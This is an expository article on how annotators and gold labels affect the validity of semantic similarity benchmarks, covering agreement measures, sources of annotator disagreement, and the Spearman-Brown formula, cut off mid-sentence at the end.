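# Annotators and Gold Labels in Semantic Similarity Benchmarks: How Source and Number Affect Validity, and What Disagreement Reveals

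## Similarity benchmarks and how their gold labels are made

A semantic similarity benchmark is a collection of texts, usually in pairs, with a score for how close the two texts in each pair are in meaning. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) treat these scores, called gold labels, as correct and use them to test language models. A model scores the same pairs, and the researchers check how closely its scores follow the gold labels.

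*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) introduced the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that annotators rated for semantic textual similarity (STS) on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the two sentences have the same meaning, a 4 that they differ only in unimportant details, and a 3 that something important differs or is missing. A 2 means that they share some details, a 1 that they share only a topic, and a 0 that they share nothing. One pair in the benchmark is "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe", which have nearly all their words in common but describe quite different scenes.

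The canoe pair has a gold label of 1.8. Gold labels in this benchmark are averages, mostly of five ratings by crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Only the averages are public, so Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected fifteen new ratings of the pair from PhD-level NLP researchers in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*. These ratings run from 0.0 to 3.5. Four are 0.5 or lower, four are exactly 2.0, and two are 3.5. Their mean of 1.65 is close to the old label but doesn't show how far apart the raters were.

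To score a model, researchers compare its whole list of scores with the whole list of gold labels, commonly by Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. They rank the pairs by gold label, rank them again by the model's score, and take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair. For *n* pairs without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues give a model's scores for three pairs, which is enough for a small worked example.

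| Pair | Gold label | Rank | Model's score | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's Supreme Court, with and without abbreviation | 5.0 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Grating a carrot, grating an orange food | 2.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Man, dog and canoe | 1.8 | 3 | 4.3 | 1 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The score is low because the three pairs were chosen to show the model's mistakes. Over the whole benchmark, the same model's correlation is 0.91.

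The 0.91 is a Pearson correlation, the measure Cer and colleagues used. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so it also depends on how close the relationship between the two lists is to a straight line. O'Shea, Bandar and Crockett (2013), in *A new benchmark dataset with production methodology for Short Text Semantic Similarity*, complained that most researchers since the 1960s had assumed that similarity ratings meet the conditions for using it. Spearman's correlation requires only that the order of the scores be meaningful. Under either measure, new gold labels can change a model's score even if the model is the same.

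In some similarity benchmarks, people rate pairs of sentences on a scale. In others, they rate pairs of words. For *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), people rated the similarity of 999 word pairs, such as "cup" and "mug", from 0 to 6. Paraphrase benchmarks use a yes-or-no label for whether two sentences mean the same thing.

A newer format, which *C-STS* (2023) introduced, has annotators rate similarity under a stated condition, for instance the number of things each sentence mentions. The reasoning behind it is that an ordinary similarity rating is a weighted sum over many aspects,

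$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}(s_1,s_2), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where each annotator picks the weights *w* silently. Somebody who gives most weight to the cast of the canoe scene (man, dog, canoe) will rate the pair high, and somebody who cares about who carries whom will rate it low. Naming one condition is meant to take that choice away.

In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), annotators choose which of two stories is closer to a third. In the paper's example, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and gives it back. In one candidate story, a man loses a backpack and finds it himself; in the other, a stranger finds and returns a lost ring. The correct answer is the ring story. A model's score is the share of its choices that are correct.

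### From a pair of texts to a published label

Two sentences drawn at random almost never have anything in common, so benchmark makers must search for pairs that fill the middle of the scale. Cer and colleagues searched for sentences whose words have similar vector representations. Hill and colleagues took 900 word pairs from a database of word associations and added 99 unassociated pairs.

The method used to search for items affects what a benchmark contains. O'Shea and colleagues objected that part of the 2012 STS data came from a corpus whose makers had filtered pairs by character and word overlap, which risks making the benchmark a test of string matching. They also found that 27% of the video-description portion opened with "A man is". Hatzel and colleagues had two language models judge each set of three stories and kept only the sets on which the models disagreed, so their annotators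 saw only hard cases.

Benchmark designers then write guidelines for the annotators. Hill and colleagues showed raters some synonyms, contrasted them with pairs that are merely related ("car" and "tyre"), and told them to trust their intuition. Hatzel and colleagues named three aspects of a story to consider (course of action, outcomes and abstract theme) but deliberately didn't say how to weight them. Even a narrow instruction leaves room for interpretation. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) points out that when the condition is the number of things in each sentence, one annotator may judge 2 and 3 similar because they are close, while another may judge them dissimilar because they are not equal.

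The items must then be rated, and benchmarks vary widely in who or what supplies the labels (the annotation source) and in how many annotators rate each item.

| Items | Annotation source | Annotators per item | How the label arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, Hill and colleagues | Crowd workers | About 50, at least 36 after exclusions | Mean |
| Sentence pairs, most 2017 tracks, Cer and colleagues | Crowd workers | 5 | Mean |
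| Spanish–English translation pairs, Cer and colleagues | One graduate student | 1 | The single rating |
| Story triples, Hatzel and colleagues | 12 experienced annotators | 2, sometimes 3 | Two matching choices |

Each translation pair has only one annotator. The best system reached a correlation of 0.34 on these pairs, against 0.83 on crowd-labelled pairs in the same two languages. Cer and colleagues attribute the gap to the fine distinctions that translation errors call for. That is plausible, since the translation sentences are longer and most of the pairs are close in meaning. But some of the gap may come from the labels, and it is impossible to tell how much with one rater per item.

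When an item has several ratings, benchmark creators combine them into a consensus label by averaging graded ratings or taking a majority vote on yes/no ones. More ratings make the average steadier. Combining ratings can involve a lot of cleaning. Hill and colleagues shifted the ratings of 32 people by one point because they were consistently high or low, and excluded 99 of their 500 raters. They excluded most of these for agreeing poorly with the other raters, so the agreement they reported partly results from this filtering.

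Adjudication is a way to resolve disagreements between annotators. Hatzel and colleagues collected two judgments on each of 1,237 story triples. The annotators agreed on 831 and disagreed on 406. A third annotator broke the tie for 208 of these, and the other 198 were left out of the final dataset of 1,039 triples.

The last stage is release, when most of the evidence about the earlier stages is lost. According to Wang and colleagues, almost every public STS dataset contains only average ratings; the exceptions they found were two small biomedical sets of about 100 and 1,000 examples. Outsiders who want to know how well the original raters agreed usually have to trust the published figure or collect new ratings.

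### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how closely different annotators' labels for the same items match. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that careless annotators will also agree some of the time, and very often if one label is common.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026),

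$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect if each annotator kept to their own overall proportions but labelled independently of the other. Suppose that annotators A and B each decide whether 100 sentence pairs are paraphrases.

| | B: paraphrase | B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: paraphrase** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A: not** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
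| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If two annotators each label 80 of 100 pairs "paraphrase" and the other 20 "not", and they agree on 80 pairs, observed agreement (*p*ₒ) is 0.80. By chance, both would answer "paraphrase" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and "not" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so expected agreement (*p*ₑ) is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. If the 80 agreements were split evenly between the two labels, *p*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60, with percentage agreement unchanged.

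Real data can be more extreme. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), people checked whether papers state their annotators' country of origin. They agreed 88.7% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was slightly below zero because hardly any papers state it.

That figure was a Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

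Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. With squared differences on the 0 to 5 scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1, and one between 0 and 5 counts as 25. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, thought such weighted coefficients were better suited to many annotation tasks, but warned that their values are harder to interpret.

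A common rule of thumb treats a kappa above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. The story triples reached an alpha of 0.33. Hatzel and colleagues call the task highly subjective and note that they had already removed the easy cases, so the low agreement reflects the choice of triples as much as the annotators.

For graded ratings, researchers more often report one of two correlations. Average pairwise correlation is the mean correlation over all pairs of raters. The other measure correlates each rater with the mean of all the others, then averages over raters. It is typically higher, because individual quirks partly cancel in the mean. For the SimLex-999 word pairs, *SimVerb-3500* (2016) reports 0.67 pairwise and 0.78 against the mean. For a Thai version of WordSim-353, an older word-pair set, *Word Similarity Datasets for Thai* (2019) reports 0.58 and 0.73.

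The choice of agreement measure matters when someone claims that a machine has matched people. On the English WordSim-353, Hill and colleagues report pairwise agreement of 0.61 between raters and a score of 0.71 for a model. The model's score is higher than the pairwise figure but lower than the 0.76 correlation between one rater and the mean of the rest. The second comparison is fairer because the model's score is also a correlation with a mean. More generally, *Counting on Consensus* (2026) cautions that scores from different agreement measures are not always comparable. A kappa of 0.6, for example, is a different amount of agreement from a correlation of 0.6.

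### Reliability and validity

Agreement among annotators is evidence of reliability, the extent to which comparable annotators would produce the same labels if they repeated the work. Reliable labels can still lack validity, the extent to which they measure what people use the benchmark to measure.

The standard example is WordSim-353, which researchers long used as a test of similarity. Its raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, more than they gave "car" and "train". Coffee is a drink and a cup is a container, so the rating makes no sense as a judgment of similarity. But the raters were following their instructions, which, as quoted by Hill and colleagues, used the word "similarity" and then defined the top of the scale as words that are "VERY closely related". A thousand more raters with the same instructions would only have produced a more stable rating near 6.8, and a model that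 correctly rated the two words as dissimilar would still have scored lower for it.

The ratings with the highest agreement can be the wrong ones to use. *SuperSim* (2021) contains both similarity and relatedness ratings for Swedish words, and its average pairwise correlation between annotators was 0.67 for similarity and 0.73 for relatedness. A researcher who wanted to measure similarity but chose between the two sets by agreement alone would pick relatedness.

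Sentence benchmarks also mix relatedness with similarity, though to a lesser degree. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related*, note that the lower points of the STS scale partly reflect relatedness, since two sentences need only share a topic to score 1. For example, a sentence about a woman playing the violin and one about a young lady who enjoys listening to the guitar get that score.

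They also built a dataset labelled specifically for relatedness. To test its reliability, they randomly split the annotations into two halves and computed scores from each. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84. They then took 50 pairs from each one-point band of the STS scale and compared the relatedness and similarity rankings within each band. The correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.67. These figures overstate the difference between relatedness and similarity, because correlations within a narrow band are bound to be low and the similarity labels are themselves noisy. Even so, 0.19 is a very low correlation for two sets of labels that are both treated as measures of closeness in meaning.

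### What papers disclose about their annotators

To judge a benchmark's labels, a reader needs to know at least who the annotators were, how many rated each item and how well they agreed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined how often NLP papers report this information. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other (79.2%).

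Papers usually report in broad terms who the annotators were, giving a recruitment source for 90.4% of tasks and some indication of expertise for 86.5%. They provide usable guidelines for only 34.1% of tasks, report the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0%, and mention training for 18.7%.

| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of annotators given | 49.5% | 68.4% |
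| Annotators per item given | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| No agreement measure named | 66% | 58% |
| Crowd workers as the source | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Authors as the source | 6.7% | 10.5% |

The number of annotators per item matters most directly for how far to trust a label, but papers now report it slightly less often than they used to. The share of tasks with no agreement measure includes some where none could apply, such as those with a single annotator, so it overstates the problem. Students, experts, hired assistants and other groups have together overtaken crowd workers as the main source of labels, rising from 32.2% to 53.1% of tasks.

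These figures cover all of NLP, of which similarity is a small part. Papers that build datasets report more than papers that evaluate a model's output, so similarity benchmarks may do somewhat better than average. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for words like "annotator", which favours authors who take annotation seriously, so they warn that their rates may be optimistic. The information that papers do report is also not always clear. When two of their human readers checked the same paper for how many annotators had labelled each item, they agreed 68% of the time.

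## Why one annotator's labels depart from the consensus

A careful annotator can still give labels that differ from the consensus. The reasons are easier to see if one writes the rating that annotator *a* gives item *i* as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{ai} = \mu_i + b_a + r_{ai} + e_{ai}$$

The item's shared value, *μ*, is the average rating that a very large group of comparable annotators would give it. The annotator's general leniency, *b*, raises or lowers all their ratings. The annotator's particular reading of the item, *r*, is a departure they would repeat on another day. Momentary error, *e*, is a departure they would not repeat, such as a slip or a lapse of attention.

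Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labels in much the same way, drawing on models from psychology and survey research that separate true answers from errors. They add a part for the item's difficulty, which can lead everyone to make the same mistake. In a set of ratings, a shared mistake looks the same as a shared value, so here it is included in *μ*. The high rating of "coffee" and "cup" in WordSim-353 is an example of such a mistake.

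Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, rate five word pairs from 0 to 10. A is lenient by one point, C is strict by one point, and B is neither.

| Pair | Shared value | A (+1) | B (0) | C (−1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, automobile | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9.0 |
| tiger, cat | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 |
| lake, river | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| mole, spy | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.7 |
| pencil, storm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

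All but three of these ratings are the shared value plus the annotator's leniency. C thinks of a cat only as a pet and takes three points off "tiger, cat". B misreads "lake" as "cake" and rates that pair three points too low. A adds five points to the pair with "mole" because A knows that a mole can be a secret agent, while most people in this example think only of the animal.

The leniencies of +1 and −1 cancel in the mean, but the other departures only shrink to a third of their size. A's five extra points still add 1.7 to the label for "mole, spy", and B's slip takes 1 off "lake, river", which reverses the order of the two pairs.

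More raters would shrink these departures further, but only those that vary from person to person. If half of all speakers know the second meaning of "mole", their reading is part of the shared value and stays in the average however many people rate the pair. Leniency doesn't affect a correlation when the same people rate every item, because it adds the same amount to every label. In crowdsourcing, different people usually rate different items, so a pair can get a high label because its raters happened to be lenient. If one person labels a whole benchmark, their leniency again doesn't affect a correlation, but no other ratings average out their readings and slips.

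The size of each part depends on the task. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people all rated the same emojis, which language models had produced for a set of sentences. Differences in the annotators' general level accounted for 29.1% of the variance analysed, their particular readings of items for 22.9%, and the items themselves for only 7.3%. A further 32.6% was residual, which includes momentary error. This case is extreme because emojis are largely a matter of taste, so the annotators' share is probably smaller for similarity.

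Chew and colleagues studied a task closer to similarity, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They modelled the chance that a label departs from the consensus, using 500 items that four annotators had labelled. That chance varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but this is partly circular because the researchers measured ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves. When they counted as errors only the labels that their own annotators later rejected, almost all the variation was between annotators.

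### Using the scale differently

The individual ratings behind WordSim-353 are public. Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016) found in *A critique of word similarity* that ratings of "tiger" and "cat" by 13 of its annotators ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the whole set, 535 of 5,189 ratings (10.3%) differed from their pair's mean by more than two points out of ten.

Batchkarov and colleagues found a similar spread in MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs with relatedness scores. Two of MEN's creators had each rated every pair from 1 to 7. Their ratings differed by more than two points on 313 pairs (10.4%), and sometimes by six, the maximum. Because they helped create the dataset, they are unlikely to have misunderstood the instructions. Their ratings also clustered, which suggested to Batchkarov and colleagues that the two raters were really using a three-point scale.

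To compare word similarity with other annotation tasks, Batchkarov and colleagues sorted the ratings into two to five equal bins and computed kappa. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.62, below the 0.7 or more that they cite for tasks such as sentiment classification. But binning ignores how far apart two ratings are. With two bins on a ten-point scale, 4.9 and 5.1 count as a disagreement, while 5.1 and 9.9 count as agreement.

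Asking annotators to compare pairs is one way to avoid differences in leniency. Bruni, Tran and Baroni, who made MEN, had crowd workers say which of two word pairs was more related, partly because each worker may have a different internal "calibration". Leniency raises or lowers both pairs alike, so a lenient person and a strict one can give the same answer. Each pair's official score is the number of times it won out of 50 comparisons. Two of the creators also rated pairs themselves. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but the average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the crowd's scores, because averaging even two people's ratings removes some of what is peculiar to each.

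Annotators also differ in how much of the scale they use, a difference that the sum of four parts leaves out. The one-point shift that Hill and colleagues applied to some raters corrects leniency but not the narrow range of someone who never rates above 4. Dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation would help, provided everyone rated a comparable mix of items.

Some people treat similarity almost as a yes-or-no matter. In *Rethinking Crowd Sourcing for Semantic Similarity*, Solomon, Cohn and colleagues (2021) gathered ratings from 1 to 5 for about 35,000 sentence pairs, with three crowd workers per pair. They took the sentences from paraphrase collections, including different English versions of the Bible, and from collections of sentences rewritten in another style, and they also mixed in random pairs. They called workers who chose 1 or 5 more than half the time "radicals"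 and those who mostly chose 2 or 4 "centrists", ignoring ratings of 3.

Solomon and colleagues then compared the ratings with automatic measures of similarity, including ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Its correlation with the radicals' ratings was 0.70, but with the centrists' it was only 0.28. They then removed workers who showed signs of unreliability, such as rating random pairs higher than real ones. The correlation rose to 0.45 for the centrists and did not change for the radicals, so some centrists had probably been careless.

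Solomon and colleagues recommend asking a yes-or-no question, but their results don't show that radicals judge similarity better. Random pairs share few words and paraphrases often share many, so anyone who gives random pairs a 1 and paraphrases a 5 will match ROUGE-1 well. "I love pizza" and "I hate pizza" share most of their words, so a rater who sees how different they are will match ROUGE-1 badly on that pair. Solomon and colleagues mention that the automatic measures may miss nuances that some annotators see.

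The selection of workers also favoured radicals, because this comparison included only workers whose ratings had a variance above 1. A worker who gave equal numbers of 2s and 4s would have a variance of about 1, right at the cut-off. In any mixed panel, radicals have more influence on the average because a 1 or a 5 moves it further than a 2 or a 4.

Some annotators do use the middle of the scale. In *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages* (Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, 2009), three annotators rated 1,530 pairs of sentences containing the same word, from 1 to 5, for how similar the word's two meanings were. All three used the whole scale. The most common rating was 1 for "bar", 3 for "raw" and 5 for "work". The annotators still often disagreed about particular pairs. They gave ratings of 2, 3 and 4 to a pair in which "charges" means accusations in a debate about practical thinking and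 criminal charges in a news report. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.55.

### Reading the item differently

People also have different ideas of what makes things similar. In a study co-written by the psychologist Lupyan, people answered questions such as whether a penguin is more similar to a chicken or a dolphin. Under identical instructions, some people gave more weight than others to whether things belong to the same category, as penguins and chickens do because both are birds. People who did this with animals tended to do it with man-made objects too. Such a preference raises some ratings and lowers others, so subtracting a person's overall leniency won't remove it. If one person with this preference labels a whole benchmark, models that weight categories similarly will get higher scores.

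Annotators can disagree about what a word means even when they are given its dictionary senses. In another experiment, Erk and colleagues showed three annotators a sentence about "arguments" over an anthology of women's literature and asked how well each dictionary sense applied. For the sense "line of reasoning", the annotators answered 3, 4 and 1. Raters in a similarity task usually have no list of senses, and a sense they don't know can't affect their judgment. In their sentence-pair experiment, Erk and colleagues offered a "Cannot Decide" option, which annotators used for nine pairs. Without that option, an annotator who doesn't understand a word has to guess, and the guess is recorded like any other rating.

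The rating alone also doesn't show whether an annotator misread the sentences. A high rating for the canoe pair may come from a careful reader who gave most weight to the shared participants, or from someone who skimmed the sentences and missed who carries whom.

### The order of presentation

An annotator's rating can also depend on the item that came before. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested this on ratings of machine translation, where workers judged how much of the meaning of a reference translation a machine's version conveyed. At least 15 people rated each batch of 100 pairs. Mathur and colleagues predicted each rating *Y* from the same worker's previous rating and the average rating *G* of the current item:

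$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G + \eta$$

If the previous item had no influence, β₁ would be zero. It was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. The positive values mean that workers tended to rate a translation lower after a bad one and higher after a good one, perhaps because they used the last rating as a starting point. For reliable workers, the effect faded as they worked through a batch.

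Averaging scores from several workers helped surprisingly little. With one worker per item, translations that followed a low-rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations below those that followed a high-rated one. With 15 workers the gap was still 0.12, because all 15 had seen the items in the same order and so made the same error. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the errors are independent and average out.

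The recommendation also affects agreement figures, because order effects that raise agreement when annotators share an order cause disagreement when their orders differ. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so shifts like this may explain some of the differences between their scores.

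Labels can also drift over a session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 908 people who labelled tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Fatigue may be the cause, but this can't be confirmed from the data. The effects are small, and nobody seems to have measured them for sentence similarity.

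### The Finnish Paraphrase Corpus

*Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021) shows the combined effect of these differences when trained annotators do the labelling. It introduces a corpus of 53,572 pairs of Finnish texts, mostly from alternative subtitles for the same films and television episodes. Of these pairs, 45,663 occur naturally, and annotators rewrote the other 7,909 to make them full paraphrases.

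The labels run from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (interchangeable in any context). A 3 means the texts have the same meaning in their present context but not necessarily elsewhere. For instance, "911" and "Emergency number" get a 3 because 911 could also be a count and isn't the emergency number everywhere. Annotators can add flags to a 4 if one text is more detailed, if the style differs, or if there is a minor deviation such as "this" for "that". Counting combinations of flags, there are more than a dozen possible labels.

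After a training phase, most examples had a single annotator. The annotators had a 17-page manual and could bring difficult cases to a daily meeting. To monitor consistency, Kanerva and colleagues regularly had two people label the same batch independently. The whole team then discussed the conflicting labels and agreed on a consensus label for each example. These batches contained 1,175 examples, about 2.5% of the data, and received 2,513 individual labels, since a few examples had more than two annotators.

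The team later enlarged the corpus to 104,645 pairs. They repeated the calculation on 2,025 double-annotated examples with 4,287 individual labels and got nearly the same results.

| | 2021 corpus | Enlarged corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels matching the consensus, full labels | 68.7% | 70% |
| The same, ignoring style and minor-deviation flags | 72.9% | 74% |
| Kappa, individual against consensus, full labels | 0.62 | 0.63 |
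| Kappa, annotator against annotator, full labels | 0.41 | 0.42 |

If the double-annotated batches are typical, the team would have changed nearly a third of the single labels had it discussed them all. Many of the changes would have been small. About 98% of the pairs are paraphrases at least in their context, so the annotators mostly disagreed about what kind of paraphrase each pair was. The labels are therefore more trustworthy than 68.7% suggests for deciding whether two texts are paraphrases, but using them to test whether a model can tell a 3 from a 4 requires more care. The test portion of the 2021 corpus has 4,589 natural examples, and about three-quarters of them would have single labels even if all the double-annotated examples were in it.

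Some labels departed from the consensus because the guidelines changed. While preparing the enlarged corpus, the team reviewed early examples, especially those with style and minor-deviation flags. They inspected 5.7% of all examples and corrected about 30% of those, mostly from the first two months. An annotator who followed the early guidelines could have produced labels that the team later considered wrong.

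The gap between the two kappas also implies that conflicts were common. An accuracy of 68.7% and a kappa of 0.62 correspond to a chance agreement of about 0.18. If chance agreement between two annotators was similar, a kappa of 0.41 means they chose the same full label about half the time.

Both kappas are imperfect measures of an individual's accuracy. The 0.41 is probably too low because the other annotator also makes mistakes, and the 0.62 is probably too high because the annotators' own labels helped form the consensus. The team discussed only conflicting labels, so any label that both annotators chose automatically became the consensus.

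To see the effect, suppose that the team settles every conflict correctly. A correct label then always counts as correct. A wrong label counts as wrong if the two annotators disagree, but if both make the same mistake, it becomes the consensus and both get credit for it. So

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + \text{share of examples with the same mistake twice}$$

If two people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would be right half the time. They would give the same wrong answer on another quarter of the examples, so each would score 75% against the consensus.

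The word-pair example shows a similar effect with averages. Annotator A's ratings have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the mean of all three annotators, but only 0.7 with the mean of B and C.

In the Finnish corpus, two annotators would rarely make the same mistake independently, because there are so many possible labels. When they agree on a wrong label, shared habits are a more likely cause, since the annotators had the same manual and often consulted each other. Some of these habits are deliberate conventions. For example, the team ignores common knowledge, so mentioning that an apple is a fruit doesn't make a sentence count as more detailed. Two annotators who know this rule will agree, but a newcomer might well flag the sentence as more detailed.

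An independent panel would help measure this. Several people who hadn't labelled the 1,175 examples would label them without seeing the old labels and form their own consensus. Mistakes that both original annotators made would then count as errors. If the panel used the team's manual, a lower score for the original labels would point to shared mistakes. Without the manual, the score would also reflect the team's conventions, which matters to anyone who uses the corpus to test paraphrase in the ordinary sense.

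*A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017) compared crowd workers' labels with an expert's independent labels on 300 sentence pairs from Twitter. The majority vote of six workers agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.74. If the expert's labels were correct, 87% of the pairs that the majority called paraphrases were paraphrases, and the majority found 79% of all the paraphrases. A single worker would probably do worse. The paper also checked individual workers by comparing each one's labels with the majority vote of the others, so that no worker got credit for agreeing with themselves.

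## How many annotators a label needs

How much averaging improves a label depends on the number of annotators and on how closely any two of them agree. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for this in 1910. It follows in a few lines if one keeps the item's shared value *μ* and lumps everything else in a rating together as the annotator's departure *d*:

$$x_{ai} = \mu_i + d_{ai}$$

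Across the items of a benchmark, the shared values have a variance *V* and the departures a variance *D*. Suppose that one annotator's departures are unrelated to another's and to the shared values. Two annotators' ratings then have only *μ* in common, and the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{V}{V+D}$$

The mean of *k* annotators contains the same shared value, but its departure is an average of *k* unrelated ones, which has a variance of *D*/*k*. If a second panel of *k* comparable people rated the same items, the correlation between the two panels' means would be

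$$R_k = \frac{V}{V + D/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The last step multiplies the numerator and denominator by *k*/(*V* + *D*). The result is the Spearman-Brown formula, where *R*ₖ is the reliability of a label that averages *k* ratings.

| Correlation between two annotators (*r*) | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
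| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The returns diminish quickly. At *r* = 0.5, the second and third annotators together add 0.25 to the reliability, the fourth and fifth add 0.08, and the next five between them add another 0.08. Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of annotators needed for a chosen reliability:

$$k = \frac{R_k(1-r)}{r(1-R_k)}$$

A reliability of 0.9 takes 21 annotators at *r* = 0.3, nine at 0.5 and four at 0.7.

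All three values of *r* are realistic for similarity ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.69 for similarity of form, 0.47 for overall similarity and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would therefore take about four annotators for form and eleven for meaning. When the annotators rated some pairs a second time, their ratings changed by a third of a point or less on average, so most of their disagreement was probably not due to momentary slips. Asking the same person twice would have helped much less than asking a new person.

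In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which, unlike the ordinary correlation, counts differences in leniency as disagreement. For the original ratings, it was 0.590 for a single rater and 0.950 for the mean of 13, close to the formula's 0.949. They then had crowd workers rate all 353 pairs again in two new rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each. Agreement between these rounds, measured by alpha, was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13. A prediction from only two ratings per pair stayed close to the measured values up to 13 ratings.

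Wong and Paritosh mainly object that dataset papers report the agreement between individual annotators even when everyone uses the averaged labels. A reader who sees 0.59 for WordSim-353 may think its labels are unreliable, although the averaged labels have a reliability of 0.95. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, since the lower one measures how well the labelling process works and the higher one measures the reliability of the published data.

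### The score of a perfect model

Noise in the labels also lowers a model's score. It widens the spread of the labels without adding anything that they have in common with the model's scores, so the correlation shrinks. The attenuation formula gives the amount:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{model}}\,R_{\text{labels}}}$$

The true correlation is the correlation between the model's scores and the shared values without noise in either. A model that always gives the same pair the same score has a reliability of 1, and the labels have a reliability of *R*ₖ. A perfect model's scores equal the shared values, so its true correlation is 1 and its expected correlation with the labels is the square root of *R*ₖ.

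| Correlation between two annotators | Perfect model against one annotator | Perfect model against ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

At *r* = 0.5, the same flawless model would score about 0.71 if one person had labelled each item and 0.95 if ten had. These are expected values, so the score on a small set of items can be higher or lower. A model that has learned the annotators' own habits can also score above them.

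For WordSim-353, Hill and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 between two raters and 0.76 between one rater and the mean of the rest. The two formulas together account for these figures. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of 12 other raters has a reliability of 0.95. A single rater and that mean both measure the shared values, so the correlation between them should be √(0.61 × 0.95) = 0.76.

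### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that *r* is about the same for any two annotators and that the label is the mean of their ratings. It also assumes that items were assigned to annotators in the same way for *r* as for the labels. If different people rate different items, differences in leniency add noise to the labels, and an *r* from a few people who rated every item will be too high.

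The assumption that annotators' departures are independent is the one that fails most often. Order effects like those Mathur and colleagues found violate it if every annotator sees the items in the same order.

A misunderstanding that all the annotators share is worse. Suppose that they should rate similarity but that relatedness also influences every one of them, as it did in WordSim-353. The variance of the ratings might then consist of 0.4 from true similarity, 0.1 from the shared misunderstanding and 0.5 from personal departures. The correlation between two annotators is (0.4 + 0.1)/1.0 = 0.5. If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between the averaged label and true similarity is

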